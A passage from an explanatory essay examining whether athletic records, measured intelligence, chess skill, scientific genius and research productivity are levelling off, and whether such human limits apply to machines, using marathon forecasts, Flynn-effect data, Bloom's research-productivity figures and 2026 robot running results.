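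Other statisticians have dropped the assumption of a fixed limit. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (Arderiu and de Fondeville, 2021) takes the 100 best men's marathon times for each year from 2001 to 2019 and models the fastest 200. Its version of extreme-value theory gives each year its own ceiling, with a gradual trend to account for better training and a jump in 2018 to account for new shoes. The estimated ceiling is 1:59:43 for 2019 and 1:58:13 for 2025, a drop of 15 seconds a year.

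They expected the first official marathon under two hours in 2027, one year later than it happened. Most forecasts were further off. In a forecast published in the statistics magazine Significance, the best time of the year would drop below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and the record would perhaps do so a few years earlier.

Even a predicted limit that falls over time can fall too slowly to stay below the times athletes run. Arderiu and de Fondeville estimated a 2025 limit of 2:12:55 for the women's marathon, but Chepngetich had beaten that by three minutes in 2024. Their 2025 limit for the men's half marathon was 57:08, and extending their trend to 2026 lowers it by only about 3 seconds. Yomif Kejelcha ran 56:51 in August 2026, though officials had not yet ratified the time in early September.

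The physiologist Michael Joyner relied on physiology rather than a trend. He estimated how fast a runner could go with the best plausible combination of bodily traits, including oxygen uptake and running economy (how little oxygen the runner needs at a given speed). 220 Triathlon's *How likely was Sabastian Sawe's world record at the London Marathon* (2026) gives his estimate as 1:57:58. In Monash Lens' *How long before someone breaks the two-hour barrier in the men's marathon?*, Angus mentions a physiological estimate from 1991 that was within seven seconds of his own, which fits Joyner's figure exactly. The record then was 2:06:50, almost nine minutes slower. Sawe's record is still a minute and a half slower than Joyner's limit, so the limit has held for 35 years, but no runner has come close enough to test it.

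### The 100 metres and other old records

In the 100 metres, estimates of the men's limit have instead become slower. Einmahl and Magnus put it at 9.29 seconds. Einmahl and Smeets (2011), in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, used times up to June 2008 and got 9.51. Their forecast held up impressively when Usain Bolt ran 9.58 in 2009, which greatly improved the record but didn't reach their limit. Gruisen then got 9.55, and Einmahl and He 9.56. Nobody has beaten Bolt's time since.

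Here new data made γ more negative, from −0.11 in the original study to −0.29 in Gruisen's, which brought the estimated ceiling closer. Both studies estimated ceilings on performance in 19 events, and Gruisen's were lower in 15. The marathon was one of the four exceptions, and in three of those four events someone had broken the record between the two studies.

Einmahl and Magnus also scored how hard each record would be to beat. The score is e^(−Q), where Q is the expected number of performances better than the record under the same conditions, so a score near 1 means an improvement is very unlikely. Gruisen reports that in 2008 the women's javelin record scored 0.98, the men's marathon 0.95 and the men's 100 metres only 0.47. All three records had fallen by 2014. Barbora Špotáková beat the javelin record in 2008, although the university's press release had described it as apparently unbeatable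 on paper.

A long wait for a new record doesn't prove much either. The September 2026 edition of World Athletics' *Ratified* includes two old records that were broken that summer. Ja'Kobe Tharp ran the 110 metres hurdles in 12.75 seconds, 0.05 seconds faster than the record from 2012, and Emmanuel Wanyonyi took 0.13 seconds off a 1,000 metres record that had stood for almost 27 years. These improvements are small, at about 0.4% and 0.1%, so they fit the idea of a nearby ceiling quite well, but they show that neither old record was the limit.

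| Event and estimate | Limit | Stated conditions | Best mark since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's marathon, Joyner (1991) | 1:57:58 | Best plausible physiology | 1:59:30 (2026) | Stands |
| Men's marathon, Einmahl and Magnus (2008) | 2:04:06 | Knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time | 1:59:30 (2026) | Beaten by 4 min 36 s |
| Women's marathon, Einmahl and Magnus (2008) | 2:06:35 | Same | 2:09:56 (2024) | Stands |
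| Men's 100 m, Einmahl and Magnus (2008) | 9.29 s | Same | 9.58 s (2009) | Stands |
| Men's 110 m hurdles, Einmahl and Magnus (2008) | 12.38 s | Same | 12.75 s (2026) | Stands |
| Men's 100 m, Einmahl and Smeets (2011) | 9.51 s | Near future | 9.58 s (2009) | Stands |
| Men's marathon, Gruisen (2017) | 1:59:55 | Present knowledge, equipment and drug rules | 1:59:30 (2026) | Beaten by 25 s |
| Women's marathon, Gruisen (2017) | 2:15:17 | Same | 2:09:56 (2024) | Beaten by 5 min 21 s |
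| Men's marathon, Angus (2019) | 1:58:05 | 1-in-10 odds, steady innovation | 1:59:30 (2026) | Stands |
| Men's marathon, Arderiu and de Fondeville (2021) | 1:58:13 | For 2025, if the trend continued | 1:59:30 (2026) | Stands |
| Women's marathon, Arderiu and de Fondeville (2021) | 2:12:55 | Same | 2:09:56 (2024) | Beaten by 2 min 59 s |

The table includes more marathons than a fair sample would. Einmahl and Magnus gave limits for 21 events, and by May 2017 athletes had beaten only one, the limit for the men's marathon. But that count overstates the method's accuracy, because almost no plausible sprinter could have beaten its limit of 9.29 seconds for the 100 metres. A better test is whether a limit stays close to the record and still holds, and the later estimates for the 100 metres have passed that test so far.

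### The twenty-year forecast from 2007

Berthelot and colleagues summarised their forecast by saying that half of all records would improve by no more than 0.05% in the twenty years after 2007. That summary overstates what they calculated, but it can be tested against later results.

Gruisen's thesis covers 26 records, in the same 13 events for men and women: eight races from the 100 metres to the marathon, three throws, the high jump and the long jump. Athletes improved ten of them between October 2007 and May 2017, each by more than 0.05%. (Any new record in the sprints and hurdles meets that threshold, because a hundredth of a second is more than 0.05% of a time under 20 seconds.) At least five others have improved by that much since then: the women's marathon and high jump, and the men's 10,000 metres, shot put and discus. That makes at least 15 of the 26, and the deadline has not yet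 passed.

The forecast has therefore already failed for these events, but only narrowly, since 13 would have been half. The original study also covered swimming, cycling and other sports, where the share could differ. The sizes of the improvements are stronger evidence against the forecast. The study estimated that records in 2007 were at 99% of their ceilings on average, but the men's marathon record has since fallen by 4%.

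### What moved the marathon

Shoes are the best-measured cause. In 2017 Nike released the Vaporfly, a racing shoe with light, springy foam and a curved carbon-fibre plate, and its rivals followed. Arderiu and de Fondeville summarise the research on its effects:

- In laboratory tests, the shoes reduced the energy cost of running by about 4%. In theory this makes a runner only 2 to 3% faster. The tests were short and used small groups of runners below the top level.
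- A comparison of elite marathon times with and without the shoes found an improvement of 1 to 3%.
- The best times of each season from 10 km to the marathon fell by 0.5 to 2% between 2016 and 2019.

These ranges are wide compared with the improvement the shoes are supposed to explain. The record fell by 207 seconds, or 2.8%, from Kimetto to Sawe. A 0.5% effect would account for less than a fifth of that, and a 2% effect for nearly three-quarters. Seasonal comparisons also include anything else that changed in those years. And the shoes can't explain why the limit predicted in 2006 failed, because Kimetto beat it three years before the Vaporfly came out.

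Small gains in efficiency matter a great deal in the marathon. *A minimal power model for human running performance* estimates that a runner with the endurance behind the 2018 record of 2:01:39 would need only about 1% better running economy to finish in 1:59:58. Lighter shoes or slightly better training could therefore plausibly produce a record.

The effect of pacing is harder to isolate. In 2019 Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya ran 1:59:40 in Vienna, two minutes faster than his official record, in a staged event that didn't count as a record. According to Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026), he had 41 pacemakers taking turns, a car projecting a laser line onto the road, and drinks delivered by bicycle. The two-minute gain combines the effects of this help with those of the shoes and the course. Sawe ran faster without that help. He had ordinary pacemakers for the first part of the race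 and ran with Kejelcha until about the last mile, covering the first half in 60:29 and the second in 59:01.

National Herald's *Marathon world can't keep calm about Sawe* adds mild weather, a flat course and a strong field, and suggests that each might be worth tens of seconds, though this is a guess. Angus also lists fuelling (what runners eat and drink before and during the race) among the things that had to go right, but doesn't quantify its effect.

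There is probably still untapped running talent. According to 220 Triathlon, Angus observed that the best African men are about 2.5% faster than the best European men, while the best African and European women are equally fast. He suspects that many women who could break records in Africa never get the chance to compete. Sawe began racing internationally on the roads only at 26. A larger pool of runners would allow faster times even if runners' bodies and shoes did not improve.

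Luck may also matter more in a marathon than in a sprint. According to an article in Outside, getting everything right in one race is so hard that marathon records should keep falling. By the article's count, the men's record fell three times in the decade to 1921 and four times in the decade to 2017. If chance alone had produced the records, they would have become much rarer over that time.

Doping makes all of this less certain. Chepngetich received a three-year ban after testing positive for a diuretic in 2025, but her record from the previous year stands because it predates the test. If some of the times in a dataset depended on drugs, a ceiling estimated from them is too fast for clean athletes. Better testing can then make a record last for decades even if athletes haven't reached a natural limit. In 2017, the women's records in the 100, 200, 400 and 800 metres, the shot put and the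 discus still dated from the 1980s. We can't tell from their age alone how much of their longevity is due to physiology and how much to changes in testing.

### Limits with conditions attached

*Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* says in its abstract that its limits describe what is possible "given today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws". Sawe ran with the knowledge and shoes of 2026, so strictly speaking he didn't refute a limit based on 2006 conditions.

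This is a good answer to anyone who took 2:04:06 for the limit of the human body, but a much weaker defence of the number itself. Gebrselassie had taken more than half of the 49 seconds off the record by September 2007, and Kimetto ran more than a minute faster than the limit before the new shoes existed. Training knowledge may have improved quickly, or the estimate may have been wrong. We can't tell which, because nobody measured "knowledge" separately. If every broken limit counts as proof that conditions have changed, no result can count against the method.

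The data support the premise that athletic records converge on a ceiling only if we add "under present conditions", and past records don't tell us how long those conditions will last. In the 100 metres, conditions seem to change slowly and several estimates now agree to within a few hundredths of a second, so a limit can remain useful for decades, but a marathon limit may be out of date within a few years. Joyner's marathon figure of 1:57:58 could also turn out to be wrong, but it is more informative because he built it from oxygen uptake and running economy. If a runner beat it, physiologists could test that runner in a laboratory to find out which of Joyner's assumptions had failed.

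## Has human genius levelled off?

Genius can't be timed like a race, and people who say it has levelled off may mean different things. Some mean that the cleverest people are no longer getting cleverer. Others mean that great creators run out of ideas, or that fewer of them appear. Economists usually mean that each researcher now adds less than researchers once did. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For instance, a field could be full of brilliant people who discover very little because earlier ones had already found most of what was there.

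### IQ is a rank

Unlike height, an intelligence quotient (IQ) is a position in a ranking. The makers of a test give it to a large sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank into a score, so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 15. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people score above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160.

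If everyone became twice as good at reasoning overnight, IQ scores would not reflect the change once test makers had recalibrated the scale on a new sample. The average would still be 100, and one person in 740 would still score above 145. The highest IQ can also rise without anyone becoming cleverer, because it depends on how many people are ranked. The top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 191 among 1.6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1900, and about 195 among 8 billion.

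We therefore can't use IQ to determine whether human ability has a ceiling. IQ also has no natural zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

### Average scores rose, then fell in some countries

To find out whether people have become better at intelligence tests, psychologists have to score them against an earlier generation. Measured this way, average scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, an article about young Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points per decade.

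A gain of three points per decade adds up to 30 points over a century, so an average person today would score 130 by the standards of a hundred years ago, and half the population would beat a mark that only 2.3% once reached. It's hard to believe that half of us would have seemed gifted to our great-grandparents. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cites a warning that younger generations do better on the same standardised measures without necessarily being "smarter" in practice. The gains were also uneven. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, they were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) as on tests of crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned).

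More recently, the rise has slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries. The Danish article mentions a review that found declines in seven European countries and a broader synthesis that found them in thirteen countries on several continents. Some of the declines are as steep as the earlier gains. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* compared 19,474 secondary school students on puzzles made of shapes and found a drop of about five points in a decade. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found both gains and losses among Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, but each comparison included only around 200 people.

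| Group and test | Period | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| General population, many countries | Twentieth century | About +3 points |
| German students, reasoning with shapes | 2012–2022 | −4.7 to −5.2 points |
| Austrian pilots and controllers, verbal fluency | 1992–2016 | +3.2 points |
| Austrian pilots and controllers, verbal analogies | 1992–2016 | −3.0 points |

The best evidence on why IQ scores rose and then fell comes from Norway, where nearly all young men once took an ability test for the army. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Both the rise and the decline, which began with men born after 1975, show up between brothers. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that if the decline came from less able parents having more children, the average would fall across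 families, but younger brothers would have no reason to score lower than older ones. Something in the environment must therefore have changed, such as schooling, the media or how seriously young men take the test.

A biological ceiling could explain why Norwegians' scores would flatten, but not why they fell. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* suggests that in countries where scores stagnated, better nutrition, medical care and schooling may raise scores less and less once most people have them. So the smaller gains in average test scores, and the losses in some places, don't show that human intelligence has reached a ceiling.

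These are also averages, and an average can rise because fewer children grow up malnourished, without the best thinkers getting any better. We need a different kind of evidence for the best thinkers.

### Judging chess players by their moves

Chess is one of the few intellectual activities in which we can directly compare the best performers of different eras, because records of their moves survive. Elo ratings alone can't show whether top players have improved, because they measure players against their contemporaries. A rise in the top rating could reflect better chess or rating inflation, in which the same level of play earns a higher rating than it used to.

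Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, got around this by judging the moves and ignoring the results:

1. A strong chess program evaluates the possible moves in each position. It searches deeply enough that, ideally, it is far ahead of the best humans.
2. The researchers compare the moves that people chose with those evaluations. Two numbers summarise a player: sensitivity, which reflects how well he distinguishes moves of similar value, and consistency, which reflects how reliably he avoids bad ones.
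3. They work out these numbers for large sets of tournament games by players with known Elo ratings. This links each quality of play to a rating.
4. They can then take games from any period and read off the rating that fits the moves.

Judging moves instead of results removes the effect of the opponents' strength and also gives much more data. Regan (2012) observes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional who plays 50 games in a year considers that a lot. Fifty results are a small sample, but if each game contains 30 real decisions, there are 1,500 moves to judge.

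Regan and Haworth found little or no rating inflation, meaning that a given Elo rating stood for much the same quality of play over time. The moves of the world's top players have steadily improved, and their official ratings have also risen. Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785 in 1972, Garry Kasparov at 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen at 2882 in 2014. If the scale stayed fixed, Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about 64% against Fischer at his. Ratings may have run 30 to 50 points too high around the 1990s, so the gains in between are less certain, but ratings from the 1970s seem fairly comparable with recent ones.

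The best human chess has therefore improved, though human brains may not have. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan writes that today's players know more about chess than their predecessors and have to prepare their openings with computers "just to stay in place". A modern grandmaster can draw on Fischer's discoveries and on the analysis of engines stronger than any human. This is a little like better shoes lowering marathon times without changing the runners' legs.

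Carlsen's record has stood for more than a decade. This may mean that gains at the very top are getting smaller, but long waits between records are normal even without a ceiling, as the arithmetic of athletic records shows, and chess has only a handful of contenders at a time. The chess evidence therefore shows top individual ability still improving, perhaps more slowly, with no sign of a ceiling so far.

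### S-curves fitted to a lifetime's work

A different claim is that each genius has a fixed supply of work to give. In the 1980s Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, counted the works of famous artists and scientists and plotted the running total against time. The totals followed S-curves. Theodore Modis, another physicist, extended the idea in his 1992 book *Predictions*. The curve is

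N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where N is the number of works so far, K is the ceiling, k sets the pace, and t₀ is the date at which half of K is complete. By Modis's fit, Mozart had already written about nine-tenths of the music he had in him when he died at 35. Most people think that an early death robbed us of a great deal of Mozart. On Modis's view it cost us very little, since his creativity was nearly exhausted.

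The close fit of an S-curve to a composer's running total can't support this inference, because we should expect a close fit whether or not creativity runs out. A running total starts at zero, never goes down, and stops growing when the person dies, which is enough to make the curve look roughly like an S. If a composer writes exactly ten pieces a year for 40 years and then dies in an accident, her output never slows down, and her total is a straight line from 0 to 400. Yet an S-curve with its ceiling at 400 still accounts for about 99% of the variation in that total.

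To estimate how much work a creator had left, one would want to see output decline before death. A few unproductive or busy years at the end of Mozart's life can greatly change the estimate of K, the curve's ceiling, and unproductive years can come from illness, debts or a lack of commissions. Early in a career, an S-curve still looks like an exponential, so the data barely constrain K. A fair test would fit the curve halfway through many careers and check how well it predicts the second half.

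Even a successful prediction would cover only how much work one person produces, not whether the fortieth symphony was better than the first or whether the next composer could surpass both. Each person's output is limited by their lifespan, but the next composer starts a new curve. These fits therefore show neither smaller gains nor a ceiling in the progress of genius across generations.

### Is scientific genius extinct?

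Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who had studied scientific genius for more than three decades, argued in Nature in 2013 that such genius may have died out. Creative scientists have ideas that are original and useful, but he reserves the word "genius" for those whose ideas are also surprising, meaning that they don't simply extend what experts already know. These people either founded a discipline, as Galileo did with telescopic astronomy, or overturned one, as Darwin and Einstein did.

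Simonton thinks scientists can no longer found wholly new disciplines or revolutionize existing ones. Instruments already reach the edge of the observable universe and the shortest-lived particles, so it's hard to imagine a whole class of natural phenomena that everyone has missed. For over a century, new disciplines such as biochemistry have been hybrids of old ones. Revolutions need what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, a buildup of results that the current theory can't explain, and Simonton sees only minor unresolved problems in most fields. He makes a possible exception for theoretical physics, where physicists have not reconciled gravity with the other forces. Large teams also do much of the leading work now, which leaves less room for someone like Einstein, who wrote four revolutionary papers in a year while working at a patent office.

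He compares science with sport, suggesting that scientists can go on winning Nobel prizes for more precise or more comprehensive work, much as athletes win gold medals by fractions of a second. But he expects science as a whole to keep advancing, and presents the approach to a limit as the worst case for some disciplines. He also doesn't think that scientists have become less able. If anything, a first-rate researcher today may need more raw intelligence than a seventeenth-century genius did, because there is so much more to learn first.

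In reply, Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?* separated the question of whether geniuses still exist from the question of whether they can still make the kind of discovery that distinguished earlier ones. Simonton's argument is about the second. If few great discoveries remain, machines would be short of them too, but if the obstacle is that no one person can learn enough, it comes from the limits of human brains and working lives, which machines may not share.

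The argument is at least open to refutation. In a related essay, Simonton (2016) describes what would change his mind. For example, a physicist's "theory of everything" could do so if it unified the four forces, made surprising and testable predictions, and forced authors to rewrite introductory textbooks. A similar unification in psychology, sociology or economics would also do so.

We often recognise such work only long afterwards, so it is too early to conclude that recent decades have produced none. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and biologists overlooked their importance until 1900. An observer in 1890 who concluded that biology had produced no new founder since Darwin would have been wrong, because Mendel had already published. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s.

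The wait may also be chance, since geniuses of this kind are so rare. If they appeared at random, on average once every 25 years, any given half-century would still have a 14% chance of containing none. Simonton also writes only about the natural sciences, so the founding of computer science in the twentieth century doesn't bear on his claim, though it does matter to whether human genius in general has run out of new subjects. His examples make it plausible that discipline-founding discoveries in natural science have become rarer, but they don't establish a ceiling, and he doesn't really claim one.

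### Counting innovations per head

In a 2005 paper, the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure innovation instead of relying on impressions. He took more than 7,000 events from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had fallen since. American patents per person peaked around 1915. Huebner compared a model in which technology grows exponentially without limit with one in which it approaches an economic limit. The second fitted better, and he estimated that the world had already reached 85% of the limit.

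That conclusion depends mostly on dividing by population. The world's population grew about fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so a chronology with the same number of entries for every year would show innovation per head falling by about four-fifths. Output per person would really have declined, but total innovation would have held steady. Many of the extra people lived in places where few could have a scientific career, so they lowered the average without having had much chance to innovate. A chronology also has limited space, so it can't give the twentieth century ten times as many entries even if ten times as much happened.

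Delayed recognition adds to the apparent fall. Imagine that achievements occur at a constant rate and that historians recognise each one after a random wait averaging 40 years, with the same chance of recognition in every year:

| Age of the achievement | Chance that historians have recognised it |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 22% |
| 30 years | 53% |
| 50 years | 71% |
| 100 years | 92% |

A historian who counted great achievements would see a steep decline towards the present, although nothing had changed. Real delays may be shorter or longer than 40 years, and some inventions have almost no delay. But every count of eminent people or important works is biased in the same direction, and the bias is largest for the most recent years, which people most want to know about.

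But delay can't explain everything in Huebner's curve. By 2004, historians had had 131 years to assess work from 1873 and 84 years for work from 1920. If recognition took 40 years on average, they would have recognised 96% of the first and 88% of the second, a small difference. Population growth better explains the early part of the decline.

Another weakness of the 85% figure is that Huebner compared only two models. He did not include one like the harmonic series, which would also fall behind an exponential but has no ceiling. His data are evidence that recorded innovations per person fell, but the ceiling comes from his choice of models.

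### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have a more systematic version of the claim. In Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the starting point is a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the percentage growth per researcher. Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, rather than a headcount. If firms hire less talented people as research expands, and pay them less, each of those people counts for less.

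Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law, which is steady growth of about 35% a year. The effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Eighteen times the effort produced the same percentage growth, so productivity per researcher fell to one eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8% a year. Deciding whose research counts is partly a matter of judgement, and other industry-wide definitions give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in the American Economic Review in 2020.

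| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 years | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 years | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 years | 6.8 |
| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years | – |

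β measures how strongly returns diminish. The pattern held in almost every case studied, including within individual companies. One exception was a measure of cotton research, in which productivity rose by 1.3% a year.

Part of the explanation may be that researchers have more to learn. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting older when they first patented and were working in larger teams. This fits Simonton's view that science now demands more preparation. Companies may also be spending a larger share of their research budgets on defending their markets, which would lower measured productivity even if discoveries were as easy as ever.

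### How chips kept improving

Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily lead to stagnation. Chips improved a millionfold while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, because research effort rose at a matching rate and the product of the two, the growth rate, stayed at 35% a year. Growth of this kind stays exponential only while research effort also grows exponentially, and a country can't raise the share of its people who work in research forever.

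Suppose that the number of researchers had never grown. Bloom and colleagues describe diminishing returns with the equation

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β) × S

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The higher the technology, the less percentage growth a researcher adds, and β controls how quickly this happens. For chips β is 0.2, so each doubling of chip density makes a researcher about 13% less productive. For the whole US economy β is 3.4, and each doubling of productivity in the economy cuts the figure by about 90%. Returns to chip research therefore diminish much more gently. Productivity per researcher fell quickly there because the technology moved through so many doublings in such a short time.

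If S is constant, we can rearrange the equation and solve it. The result is that A^β rises in a straight line:

A^β = A₀^β + αβSt

A has no upper limit, because a straight line has none. Chip density would grow as the fifth power of time, which is slower than exponential but still very fast. If research had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would still have doubled about 10 times by 2014, a thousandfold improvement, compared with nearly 22 times at the actual growth rate. Productivity in the economy as a whole would have grown far more slowly. Starting from a growth rate of 1.5%, it would take about 187 years to double, compared with 46 if that rate held steady.

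A formula that fits four decades may not hold for the next four, and transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom. But the calculation shows that Bloom's evidence is compatible with unlimited growth, even with a fixed number of researchers. That evidence suggests that gains per researcher have shrunk, in some cases drastically, but it includes no estimate of a ceiling.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

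For this measure, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage. They acknowledge that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Suppose a team of plant breeders adds two bushels per acre every year. That is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels but only 2% when it is 100, so by this measure the team's productivity has halved even though it adds as many bushels as before. According to the OECD, the dispute is mainly about whether such a measure is the right way to judge if ideas have become harder to find.

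The strongest recent reply measures ideas separately from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to US Census records of companies from 1977 to 2021. They used patents as a measure of ideas to test whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. Patenting within a firm also became more responsive to research spending. A firm that spent 10% more on R&D got about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.7% more towards the end (elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). Both increases are below 10%, so an individual firm still faces diminishing returns at any given moment. The extra patents do not seem to be trivial. The researchers found similar increases per dollar when they repeated the analysis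 with citations and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

The link between ideas and growth did not weaken. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. The growth left over after accounting for patents, which depends on everything else that affects a firm, did decline.

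Other census data support the same conclusion. *The Rising Returns to R&D* found that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It attributes weak overall growth to discoveries becoming obsolete sooner as firms overtake each other. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes it to markets instead, citing evidence that the most productive firms no longer win customers from weaker ones as readily as they once did, so a good invention does less for the economy.

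These findings are a serious challenge to the idea that researchers have become less inventive, but they don't overturn Bloom's arithmetic. Patents cover only some ideas, and firms keep others secret. As Fort and colleagues themselves point out, their elasticities concern the flow of new patents, which can increase without raising the growth rate of the total. A laboratory with 1,000 patents that adds 100 in a year grows its stock by 10%. When it has 2,000, another 100 is only 5%. The laboratory is as inventive as ever by Fort's measure and half as productive by Bloom's. (The total stock of US patents has in fact been growing faster, so this can't be the whole story.)

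The market explanation also fits some cases better than others. Farmers may not buy a better seed, in which case it won't affect the yield figures. But chipmakers have had plenty of customers for denser chips, and they still needed 18 times the research effort to keep density doubling at the same rate. At least in that industry, each doubling probably did become harder.

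## Do the limits of human bodies and brains apply to machines?

The argument for levelling off works only if whatever slows athletes and thinkers also slows AI. People slow down partly because their basic design hardly changes. Training, shoes and books can improve what a body or brain does, but today's sprinters and physicists have essentially the same muscles and neurons as their great-grandparents. Engineers, by contrast, can replace any part of a machine or start again with a different design.

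### What limits a runner

A muscle's force depends mainly on its cross-section, but its weight depends on its volume. If a runner doubled in height and kept the same proportions, her muscles would have four times the cross-section but eight times the weight to move. Sprinters therefore can't keep gaining speed by getting bigger. Muscle fibres also produce less force the faster they contract.

Over longer distances, oxygen supply matters more. The heart can pump only so much blood per minute, and the blood can carry only so much oxygen, which is why Joyner based his estimate of the fastest possible marathon partly on oxygen uptake.

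Runners also have to get rid of heat. Popular Science's *Robot dog runs a marathon faster than the average human* puts the energy cost of running at 0.37 for an average person, which means that moving a body forward one metre takes 0.37 times the energy needed to lift it one metre. At that rate, a 60 kg runner would use about 1,300 watts at Sawe's marathon pace. Muscles turn roughly three-quarters of that into heat, about as much as a small electric heater gives off. (Elite runners are more economical than average, so their figure is somewhat lower.)

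Robots also have to manage energy and heat, but engineers can redesign them to use less energy and stay cooler. RAIBO2, a four-legged South Korean robot, completed a marathon in 2024 on one battery charge, with a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of only 0.25. Its designers made the limbs lighter and the motor electronics more efficient, and trained its gait in simulation with rewards for stepping softly and not overheating. It still took 4 hours 20 minutes, more than twice Sawe's time, and a person steered it remotely.

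### Robots against human running records

In 2025, 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winning robot took 2:40:42. On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50:26, according to the organisers' announcement, reported by Fortune (2026).

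The Lightning robot steered itself. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a second Lightning, under remote control, finished in 48:19. The human record at the time was Jacob Kiplimo's 57:20. Kejelcha ran 56:51 that August, still more than six minutes slower than the robot that steered itself.

Robots also beat human times on the track at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) lists the results, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives the previous year's best 100-metre time.

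| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record | Robot's time compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 10% less |
| 400 m | – | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 11% less |
| 1,500 m | – | 2:21.6 | 3:26.00 | 31% less |
| Half marathon, self-steering in 2026 | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 12% less |

The robots were much less versatile than athletes. Scott Walter, who researches robotics for an investment fund, told Live Science that engineers had saved weight by removing the wrists, the hands and many joints in the arms, hips and ankles. He called the robots "barely humanoid" and said they couldn't stop without crashing. Some robots fell, and others caught fire.

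Even so, these results show why a human record is a poor guide to a machine's limit. Lightning had 95 cm legs when it won the half marathon. Before the August games its engineers made them 10 cm longer, and it ran 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in a test event, according to Rediff's *Chinese Robot Lightning Beats Usain Bolt's 100m World Record* (2026). A coach can't lengthen a sprinter's legs. The robots must have limits too, but two years of results from a new sport aren't enough to show where they are.

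### What happened to the airspeed record

Aircraft have had much longer to approach a limit. The table compares the speed record for aircraft with the average speed of the men's 100 metres record.

| Year | Men's 100 m record | Average speed | Airspeed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 10.6 s | 34.0 km/h | 174 km/h |
| 1939 | 10.2 s | 35.3 km/h | 755 km/h |
| 1976 | 9.95 s | 36.2 km/h | 3,530 km/h |
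| 2026 | 9.58 s | 37.6 km/h | 3,530 km/h |

Sprinters got about 11% faster over more than a century, while the airspeed record rose twentyfold in 64 years and then stopped. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the rise to three or four generations of technology. Engineers improved each type of engine until it approached its limit, then replaced it with a better type.

Propellers work badly when their tips approach the speed of sound, so a forecaster in 1939 could have correctly predicted that propeller aircraft would soon stop getting much faster. That limit applied only to propeller aircraft, and jet engines soon allowed planes to fly faster.

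Alexander attributes the halt in aircraft speed records after the last generation to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything faster. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, holds the record. Alexander calls its engines ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress incoming air, though they were technically turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed.

The ceiling also depends on the rules. In 1967 the X-15 flew at about 7,270 km/h, roughly twice the Blackbird's speed. The flight doesn't count toward the Blackbird's record because the X-15 used a rocket and launched from a bomber in midair.

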